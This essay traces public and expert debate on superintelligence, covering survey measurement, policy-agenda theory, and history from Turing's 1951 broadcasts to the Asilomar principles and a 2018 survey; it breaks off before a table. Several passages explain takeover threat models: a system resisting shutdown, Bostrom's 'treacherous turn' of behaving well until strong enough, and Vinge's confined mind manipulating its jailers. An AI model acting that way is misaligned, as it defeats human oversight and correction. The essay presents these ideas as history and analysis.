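# Public debate on superintelligence: why it stayed among specialists, and how it might be broadened

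## What public debate means and how it can be measured

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. People have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone could build it and what governments, companies and scientists should do about the prospect. Before 2023, the argument stayed mostly within a small specialist network of academics, charities, company researchers and writers on online forums. By the autumn of 2026 the subject had entered mass politics, though organised public discussion of it was still scarce.

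Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar term than superintelligence and requires less capability. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses it for machines that match or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks. Pollsters often leave "superintelligence" undefined, so one respondent may picture a better chatbot and another a hostile machine from a film. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

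The argument for concern about superintelligence starts with how modern AI systems are made. Developers train them instead of writing out their goals, and training can produce a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or that reaches the intended goal in a way nobody wanted. Engineers notice and correct such faults in a weak system, but a system far more capable than its makers might be hard to correct, because a shutdown or retraining would keep it from its goal, and the damage could then be permanent.

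Leading researchers disagree about how likely this is. Price thinks the subject deserves attention anyway, because the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it should be taken seriously. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk. Critics of such reasoning say it would forbid almost anything, provided someone can describe a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities are experts' judgements, without a record of past cases to support them, so his rule justifies investigating the risk but doesn't establish how large it is.

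### Five things to measure

"Public debate" can refer to five different things:

- awareness: having heard of an issue;
- opinion: the answer a person gives to a question, whether or not they had thought about the matter before;
- salience: how much the issue weighs with a person against other issues, for example when voting;
- deliberation: weighing reasons and evidence with other people before reaching a judgement;
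- influence on policy: the effect of any of these on what governments do.

Each aspect of public debate needs its own survey question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, has used an open question to measure awareness since December 2022. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a seven-point scale for opinion. The table shortens both. Its salience question is one that pollsters commonly use, and the last two questions are illustrative. The answers are from an invented respondent, Denise, a bus driver in Hull.

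| What it measures | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? | Nuclear war, a pandemic, "AI taking over" |
| Opinion | Is AI an opportunity or a risk to human society, from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk)? | 6 |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | Hospital waiting lists, then rents |
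| Deliberation | After talking it over with others, what is the best reason you heard for disagreeing with you about AI? | She has never talked about it with anyone |
| Influence on policy | (To her member of parliament) Has anything constituents told you about AI changed a vote or a proposal of yours? | No |

Denise is aware and worried, but her worry has no political influence. Her brother might name nuclear war, climate change and an asteroid but not AI, which makes him "unaware". He might still give AI a 6 once the interviewer mentions it.

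The open question does not prompt people to think of AI. It is also strict, because the Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" or "computers" as a mention of AI but not "technology", and a person who knows the argument well but ranks AI fourth is not counted. It therefore measures whether people readily link AI with extinction, which is narrower than whether they have heard of superintelligence. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain a very similar question. The Existential Risk Observatory has used samples as small as 300, recruited through the online platform Prolific. With 300 people, a result of 25% has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, so small changes between two rounds may be noise.

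Closed questions have a different weakness, which is that their wording can affect the answers. The polling firm YouGov revised a question about AI ending humanity so that respondents would not have to take the possibility for granted. The revised version listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if a respondent had not called the outcome impossible. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction from AI, but AI ranked below some of the other threats, as 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* noted. A ranking of threats comes closer to measuring salience than a single question about worry does, but it compares AI only with other catastrophes and not with everyday concerns such as rent.

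Levels of awareness and support can differ widely. According to PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a campaign group's collection of results, the Observatory's surveys found that American awareness rose from 7% to 15% while support for a government-mandated pause in AI development rose from 56% to 66%. If the later figures describe the same respondents, at least half of them backed a pause without having named AI as a likely cause of extinction. They may have been thinking of jobs or fraud. They did express support for a pause, but that is poor evidence that they had taken up the specialists' argument.

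A single interview cannot properly record deliberation, so researchers survey a group before and after it discusses an issue, ideally alongside a control group that never meets. Influence is even harder to measure, because a lawmaker may not know what changed her mind or may prefer to credit her voters. Researchers therefore have to supplement interviews with bills, votes and records of meetings.

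### The deficit model and its critics

Many plans for widening the debate start from the deficit model, the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. According to Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, the model predicts that people who understood the science behind nuclear energy or genetics would be much less sceptical of it. On superintelligence, the model may lead a campaigner to believe that understanding the technology would alarm people, or a company to believe that it would calm them.

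In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), the sociologist of science Brian Wynne finds that scientists first explicitly attributed public opposition to ignorance in the 1970s, when they responded to opponents of nuclear power by contrasting "real" risk with the public's "perceived" risk. He accepts that the public knows little science but rejects the use of that ignorance to explain opposition. The scientists had defined the risk as deaths from routine radiation leaks, while their opponents were also asking about waste, weapons, civil liberties and how many more plants would follow.

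Wynne's best-known case, described in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), draws on interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Scientists first said there would be no effects. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, at first for three weeks and then indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium. The acid peat of the hills does not, so caesium kept passing from the soil to plants and then to sheep.

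The farmers remembered the secrecy after a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site, and many suspected that the caesium came from there. Scientists confidently ruled this out but later conceded that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers also knew things the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test a soil treatment, farmers warned that animals used to open hillsides would lose condition and ruin the trial. The researchers ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

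The farmers were specialists in hill farming, so their case may not carry over to people with no special experience. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, held 55 focus groups on genetically modified (GM) crops with ordinary citizens in five countries. Most participants knew little about the technique, but their concerns mostly did not depend on mistaken beliefs about it. They asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided, and who would answer for unforeseen harm. They did not demand zero risk, but officials' denial of uncertainty made them distrustful, and they judged regulators mainly by past conduct. Fischhoff and Fischhoff, in *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies*, likewise concluded from surveys that people know how limited their knowledge is and still hold strong opinions on how biotechnologies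 are managed.

Survey data give the deficit model limited support. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a standardised coefficient of 0.08 between scientific knowledge and favourable attitudes, after controlling for age, sex and education. On that scale, 0 means no relation and 1 would be a very strong one. The coefficient was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general. General scientific knowledge had almost no relation to attitudes to GM food, but knowledge of biology did predict them. So relevant knowledge matters somewhat, but general science education would probably change few opinions on a particular technology.

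There is less evidence on AI, but it tends to support the same conclusion. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios drawn from a set of 71. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value, a difference that may persist even if both groups have the same information. Brauner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), awareness follows exposure to information, whereas support for regulation depends on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions.

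Wynne warns that the deficit model tends to return under new names. Instead of complaining that the public lacks facts, officials complain that it lacks trust or fails to understand that science is uncertain. He points to a 2004 plan in which the British government promised early public debate on new technologies but confined it to their impacts, and worried that public scepticism might hold the technologies back. A discussion of superintelligence on those terms would cover how to make it safe, but not whether to build it or for whose benefit.

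### How an issue reaches government

Public worry alone does not make a government act. Officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, and agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, get attention from the media and government. Signé (2026) notes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that some policies reach the agenda but are never adopted. The most widely used account of agenda-setting comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who developed it from American health and transport policy, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*.

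*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's account of policy change, in which three "streams" run at different speeds. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly, often after a sudden event, though a crisis rarely holds attention unless it confirms an existing worry. In the policy stream, specialists spend years circulating proposals and softening them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. In the politics stream, an election, lobbying or a sense that the national mood has shifted gives officeholders a motive to act. Major change becomes possible when all three streams meet, which Kingdon calls a window of opportunity. Most windows close unused, and the people who benefit from one tend to be "policy entrepreneurs", who already have a proposal and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

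On this account, public awareness after an AI accident would achieve little if nobody had a workable bill ready. A small group's years of drafting might also have no effect until an accident or a change of government gave politicians a reason to read the drafts. Much also depends on the frame, the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as one for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Superintelligence fits this description because it can be presented as a matter of extinction, jobs, children or rivalry with China, and each version suggests a different law. The framework is loose, though. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether anyone can turn the metaphor into precise, testable claims, and it is more useful for organizing a history than for forecasting.

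### Whether to involve the public

The best argument for involving the public is consent. A doctor may not expose a patient to serious danger without the patient's agreement, even when the doctor expects the patient to benefit. If the worried researchers are right, a developer of superintelligence would expose everyone alive to serious danger, including people who never use the product. Eight billion people cannot each give consent, so the nearest available substitute is a political decision made after open debate. A private decision by a few companies falls far short of that.

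Ordinary people also know things that bear on the decision. Participants in the GM focus groups told Marris and colleagues they had learned from daily experience that well-meant rules are never fully applied. Anyone assessing an AI company's safety procedures needs that knowledge, and technical training does not supply it. Public debate can also make rules last longer, because the next government can easily repeal rules that voters never accepted. Marris and colleagues blamed the European deadlock over GM crops partly on officials and companies who had misread the public's objections.

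One reason for caution about involving the public is that the subject is difficult. Whether engineers could correct a system more capable than themselves is a technical question, and nobody has the experience of such a system that the Cumbrian farmers had of sheep. Good institutions protect expert judgement from outside pressure in emergencies. Price observes that hospital managers should not be able to overrule consultants on critical care. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overrode engineers who had advised against the launch. A public impatient for cheaper medicine, or frightened by a film, could overrule a safety team in the same way.

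Opinions on an unfamiliar subject are also weakly held, as the care over question wording suggests, and a government that acts on a poll may be acting on answers people thought about for ten seconds. Weakly held opinions are easier to manipulate, and both AI companies and campaigners have reason to use whatever message works, since the companies have fortunes at stake and the campaigners believe that lives are. Kingdon describes telling simple emotional stories and assigning blame as ordinary ways to win attention. A larger debate conducted this way could lead to worse policy than a small, well-informed one.

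These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The technical objection is strong when the question is how probable a disaster is, but weak when it is how much risk to accept for what gain, because engineers have no special authority on that. Even on probability, the *Challenger* disaster gives little support for leaving matters to insiders. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's own engineers put the real figure near 1 in 100. The complaint about weak opinions counts against government by poll, but much less against citizens' assemblies and other groups chosen by lottery, which give people time and evidence before asking for a judgement. Manipulation is the hardest objection to answer, because somebody still has to choose the evidence the participants see.

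### Questions to check

"Debate on superintelligence stayed among specialists" is too vague to be right or wrong until it specifies people, years and a sense of "debate".

- Whom did the debate leave out? Newspaper readers, lawmakers and voters are different groups, and a subject can be familiar to one and unknown to another.
- In which years? The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness series begins only in December 2022. For earlier decades the evidence has to come from broadcasts, books, press coverage and official records, which reveal what was on offer to the public better than what people took in.
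- In which of the five senses? A high unprompted mention of AI would count against the claim for awareness, and a large number of voters who choose candidates over AI would count against it for salience. For deliberation the evidence would be groups of ordinary citizens weighing the arguments together, and for influence a law or vote that changed because of what the public wanted.

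## 1951 to 2013: a question raised in public and taken up by few

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told BBC listeners that thinking machines would probably overtake people and take control. Over the next half-century the statistician I. J. Good, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the software entrepreneur Bill Joy published related predictions. Although the idea appeared on national radio and in a newsstand magazine, few people outside a small circle took it up.

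### Turing on the radio

Turing gave his talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual radio network. He spent most of it arguing that a digital computer, suitably programmed, could behave like a brain. He added that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do, and that people should then feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still cut its power. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

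Turing went further in another BBC talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He also said that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this as a first statement of rapid machine takeover.

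Many people could have heard Turing. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, gives an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a Third Programme broadcast in 1949, and the BBC repeated Turing's May talk in July. "A Heretical Theory" was part of a discussion programme on the Home Service, which had 39% of the BBC's radio audience in 1949, compared with 1% for the Third Programme, according to Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*. So Turing made his bleakest prediction on the more popular network, though a discussion programme would have drawn fewer people than comedy or dance music.

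Jones found only one review of the May talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC magazine *The Listener*. Armstrong wrote that the idea of a thinking machine did not frighten him, but he disliked it as a misuse of words. More is known about a January 1952 discussion with Turing. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* puts its audience at about 100,000. When the BBC polled listeners, 54% gave it an A or A+. Some complained that nobody had defined thinking, and others called thought a God-given prerogative of man. Armstrong and these listeners argued about whether a machine could think, not about what would happen if it could.

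### Good, Vinge and Joy

Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He suggested in Good (1962), a contribution to the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, that people could educate a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He set out the idea in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

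The argument has a gap, because even if a machine can improve its own design, the next improvement may be harder. If each step is much harder than the last, progress slows instead of exploding. Good also recommended building the machine. He opened by saying that human survival depended on building it early, and he thought it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

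Few people would have come across Good's paper by chance. According to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he first presented the material to a conference at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles and to a meeting of electrical engineers. The paper then appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a technical series, and most of its nearly 60 pages concern meaning, recall and theories of the brain. When Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed earlier discussions of the question, the only authors they named besides Good for the years between his paper and 1993 were John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff. Their list is a selection, but they had good reason to include as many discussions as they could.

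Vinge presented his essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA, and a version appeared the same year in *Whole Earth Review*. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterwards. He called this moment the Singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected the idea that the machine would be docile. He argued that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that it could be confined, because a mind running millions of times faster than its jailers could give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. The word "singularity" caught on, but mostly in a hopeful sense. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in a 2005 book for a future of longer lives and greater wealth.

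Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached the widest readership of the three with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could escape control in a way that bombs cannot, because they could copy themselves, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. Critics replied that a ban would fail. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who studied the controversy, thought it would drive the work into unmonitored private laboratories. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning, told The New York Times that in early 2009 he still thought Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions" (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009).

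### A specialty forms

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and two supporters founded an organisation devoted to the subject, the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Enthusiasts debated the details on e-mail lists such as Extropians and SL4, and from 2006 the institute held a yearly Singularity Summit. Universities followed slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Huw Price helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

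The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its first extended treatment in a philosophy journal in 2010. He broke Good's paragraph into premises that critics could attack one at a time: people will build AI as capable as themselves, this AI will lead to more capable AI, and the process will repeat until it produces AI far beyond human level, unless a disaster, a deliberate halt or some other obstacle prevents it. He also noted that academics had mostly ignored Good, and that discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that academics had stayed away because the idea seemed speculative.

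Eden and his colleagues tried to bring the two sides together at conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, but concluded that a proper debate had not yet taken place (Eden 2016, *The Singularity Controversy*). None of the participants argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, which suggests that the sceptics had stayed away. The organisers then commissioned essays from both camps for an academic volume, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer, 2012), and followed each essay with a short rebuttal from a known critic. The debate in the volume was better than on the mailing lists, but its audience was hardly larger.

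### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, began a study of the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's 25 members included Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The terms of reference cited Good and Vinge, but the panel did not include Vinge, Joy, Kurzweil or anyone from the Singularity Institute.

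Nineteen members of an AAAI panel met in private in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Panel members still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was.

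The panel advised reassuring the public. It suggested telling people and organisations about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to AI's benefits and to nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse. This is close to the deficit model. Yet Horvitz and Selman's interim report gave no probability for the radical outcomes and little of the reasoning it proposed to share, and some members had just asked for research into how likely those outcomes were.

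The panel was also less united than the word "overall" might suggest. David McAllester chaired the group that dealt with pace and control. In *The Singularity* (2009), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, McAllester says that computers will definitely outthink humans eventually, and could do so within a couple of decades. Fortnow disagreed, arguing that people are "more than Turing machines".

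The New York Times put the story on its front page in July 2009. The headline was about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart people, but the article reported that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and worried more about jobs, crime and robots that kill. Horvitz told the paper that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, wanted scientists to engage the public early, before the sides became as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food.

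### The dispute over legitimacy

Eden thought the quarrel over AI was unlike most public disputes between scientists because critics denied that there was anything to discuss. They called the concern cultish, or "the rapture of the nerds", and a reader could easily conclude that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered.

He blamed two confusions. The first was that "singularity" had come to mean two nearly opposite things: machines that surpass and may endanger people, or people who use technology to make themselves superintelligent. Someone who mocked Kurzweil's hopes of defeating ageing could believe that he had also answered Good's argument about machines. The second came from films such as *Terminator*, in which a hostile computer hunts people down. Most serious writers on the risk rejected that story. They feared a machine indifferent to people, as builders are to the anthill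 under a new motorway. Showing that a computer would have no reason to hate anyone therefore did not answer their argument.

Eden co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, so he was a party to the dispute, and his account favours his own side by treating much of the opposition as misunderstanding. Yet he concedes that some versions of the singularity are incoherent and that nobody knows clearly what "artificial intelligence" means. He ends by asking for a debate left neither to "academics & experts" nor to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines", but doesn't make clear who should conduct it.

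### What the sceptics argued

Some objections were older than the films or had nothing to do with them. In the same 1951 series as Turing, the mathematician Douglas Hartree told listeners that a computer carries out its programmer's instructions "literally and blindly", so any apparent judgement is the programmer's own. Turing replied that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the orders will lead to. His reply shows that a program can surprise its author, but not that it can equal its author's intelligence, and no machine in 1951 came close to doing so.

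Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised a more practical objection in 2011. According to Eden, critics such as Allen held that each celebrated advance was a minor application of existing technology, and that the resulting systems were narrow, rigid and brittle. Even a chess program that beats the world champion cannot design another chess program. The description was fair at the time, and it bears directly on Good's argument, which depends on a machine that is good at designing machines.

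The physicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating and that superintelligence might emerge. He denied that its arrival would be a unique break in history, since on a cosmic scale more complex systems have replaced simpler ones many times. His argument weakens the case for calling the event a singularity, but humans could still be among the simpler systems replaced. Other contributors to the 2012 volume, including Selmer Bringsjord, argued that believers in the singularity were relying on faith. They had a point about evidence, because without an agreed measure of machine intelligence, nobody could show that it was rising towards a threshold.

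### How much low credibility explains

Perhaps the debate stayed small because the idea was not credible. It sounded like science fiction, its forecasts had failed, and its supporters had no working system to point to.

The link with science fiction made scholars respect the idea less. As late as 2004 Jack Copeland, a leading editor of Turing's papers, described the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". But fiction also brought the idea to people who would never have read *Advances in Computers*. Horvitz and Selman reported growing interest and concern among the general population, and some of their panel connected this with Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film. The link with fiction therefore helps explain why researchers avoided the subject, but much less why the public did not take it up.

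Failed forecasts also did damage. The machine Good had predicted did not arrive by 2000, and AI researchers had fallen short of their own hopes often enough to distrust any date. A missed date is evidence about the field's pace and its forecasters' judgment, but it doesn't refute the claim that a machine able to redesign itself would be hard to control. Turing had also allowed plenty of time, estimating in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass his conversation test with no questions barred.

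The lack of a working system seems to have mattered most to researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that its members saw no great urgency and found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Since then, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear, thanks to neural networks, an approach many researchers had abandoned. The films and Good's argument had not changed. This is one participant's impression, not a survey result, but he was a chairman of the panel, which had advised reassurance.

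The explanation is much harder to test for the wider public because, without awareness figures for these decades, nobody can distinguish people who had heard the argument and found it silly from people who had never heard it. Politicians had little to adopt even if they were persuaded. Joy wanted scientists to renounce whole fields of research and the Singularity Institute wanted more research on safe AI, but neither had a bill that a legislator could introduce.

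## 2014 to 2022: famous warnings and a specialist discussion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and within months Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were warning the public about AI. Their warnings made headlines, but no sustained public debate followed. Over the next eight years, the discussion continued mostly among researchers, donors, executives and writers, many of whom met at invitation-only events.

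### Bostrom's book and its reception

Bostrom started from Good's intelligence explosion and explained why it might end badly. He argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a superintelligence could pursue almost any aim, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Most aims would give it reasons to resist a shutdown and to acquire resources that people also need. Tests might miss the danger, because a machine that expected its makers to correct it could behave well until it was too strong for them. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" and concluded that people should solve the control problem before anyone builds such a machine.

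The famous warnings gave a mass audience the conclusion with little of the reasoning. In October 2014 the Guardian reported that Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" (cited in Garbowski, *A critical analysis of the Asilomar AI principles*, 2018). That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could bring the human race to an end. Futurism's *What is AI?* attributed the sudden headlines to recent breakthroughs that experts had thought were decades away only five years earlier. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer complained in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) that every other news article on AI came with a picture from *The Terminator*. Those pictures made it easy for readers to confuse the argument with the film's plot, as Eden also complained.

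None of the three famous men was an AI researcher, and many AI researchers had doubts. In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at the AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, where Conitzer thought him the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that speaking there gave him undeserved credibility. Others called for open minds but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse his ideas. Most shrugged and went back to work. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a supportive laugh when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he accepted that the problem made this unavoidable. Moshe Vardi of Rice University asked the audience to imagine that people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only its possible abuses.

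Conitzer attributed the reluctance to the field's history. Early AI programs had solved toy problems and then failed on real ones, and funding fell in what researchers call an "AI winter". Those who stayed in the field learned to avoid anything that looked like hype and earned their colleagues' respect with better algorithms. Many also believed that essential components of human-level AI were still missing.

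Conitzer questioned this confidence because most researchers had also dismissed neural networks before the latest breakthroughs. He held a research grant from a charity concerned about AI risk, but wrote a year later that he was "quite sceptical" of human-level AI arriving soon.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

That charity was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. It held its first big conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the organisers, along with Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI's 2009 panel.

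The 2009 panel had left out Vinge and the Singularity Institute. In Puerto Rico, Vinge and Yudkowsky joined a discussion called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", after talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Other sessions covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. FLI names about 80 people in the group photograph. None of the listed speakers or panellists was a politician, trade unionist or consumer group representative.

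FLI admitted no journalists to the meeting and did not publicise it until it was over. It also applied a version of the Chatham House rule, under which nobody could share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. FLI said it did this to encourage candour. A professor who thought that colleagues would mock an interest in superintelligence could discuss the idea there without the press reporting it.

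The meeting produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for AI that is "robust and beneficial" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research grants. According to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter*, tens of thousands of people supported this letter and a second one on autonomous weapons. Members of the public could sign, but the first letter mainly called for research, which few of them could do.

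### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later FLI held a conference at Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel had also met. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists nearly 160 attendees, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division spoke on a policy panel, so the guests were more varied than in Puerto Rico. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker.

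The main conference lasted two and a half days, with one afternoon on superintelligence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Siskind, who attended, thought this arrangement was shrewd. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he joked that guests could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment and had merely been nearby when Musk talked about superintelligence. One speaker wanted to break the "taboo" on safety research, and described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in it from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Siskind thought the conference had convinced everyone that everyone agreed such research was valuable, whether or not they really did.

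The rules on publicity were looser than in Puerto Rico. FLI called them a "FrieNDA", a pun on the abbreviation for non-disclosure agreement. FLI published talks only with the speaker's approval but expected to post nearly all of them, and videos of most of the main sessions are online. Siskind reported that the policy discouraged people from writing about who had said what.

The result was 23 principles. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose them. Staff drew up a list from published reports and revised it after surveying the attendees. Small groups then rewrote the principles at the conference, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The principles cover topics from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the last one limits the development of superintelligence to serving "widely shared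 ethical ideals" and benefiting all humanity.

The principles drew such broad support partly because their wording committed signers to little. One principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Both people who expect superintelligence and people who doubt it could accept that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed, but said the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger, and that he worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists. Siskind called most of the principles "generic platitudes", though he had heard that they nearly caused a fight at some tables.

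### What the public could contribute

Outsiders could comment only after the attendees had settled the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invited online comments on each principle, and moderators could refuse any that were rude, unconstructive or unfit for an academic workplace. People could also sign the list, and an early count by the institute recorded 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution, after little public argument about them.

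Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this repeated the main fault of the 1975 conference. There, molecular biologists defined the risk of genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety, which they were best placed to solve, and the public had to react to a question experts had already framed. When veterans of that conference met again in 2000, they agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had polarised, scientists' assurances had failed to calm the dispute over GM food, and commercial interests had undermined the scientists' claim to regulate themselves. Commercial interests were even stronger at Asilomar in 2017, where heads of AI companies helped write the principles.

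Blue and Hogan wrongly put attendance at over 1,000 and count Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of AI companies, among the absent. FLI's list of attendees is far shorter and includes her. Their main complaint does not depend on either error, because nobody outside the meeting could change its agenda, even though a critic who attended could change the wording of a principle.

In a note to its *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) defends holding invitation-only meetings of experts on the ground that they improve common understanding. FLI was also willing to hear other views. In its 2017 podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies*, it asked Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe, two scholars of technology and society, how the public could have a say as technology companies grew more powerful, but the podcast did not itself give the public a way to participate.

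### What Americans thought in 2018

The best evidence on public opinion in these years comes from a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and GovAI published the results in January 2019. Each respondent rated the likelihood and impact over the next ten years of five global risks, drawn at random from a list of 15, so 573 people rated AI.

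GovAI's *Appendix B* assigns a number to each answer, such as 50% for "equally likely as unlikely". The middle column of the table shows the average of those numbers, excluding people who said they did not know.

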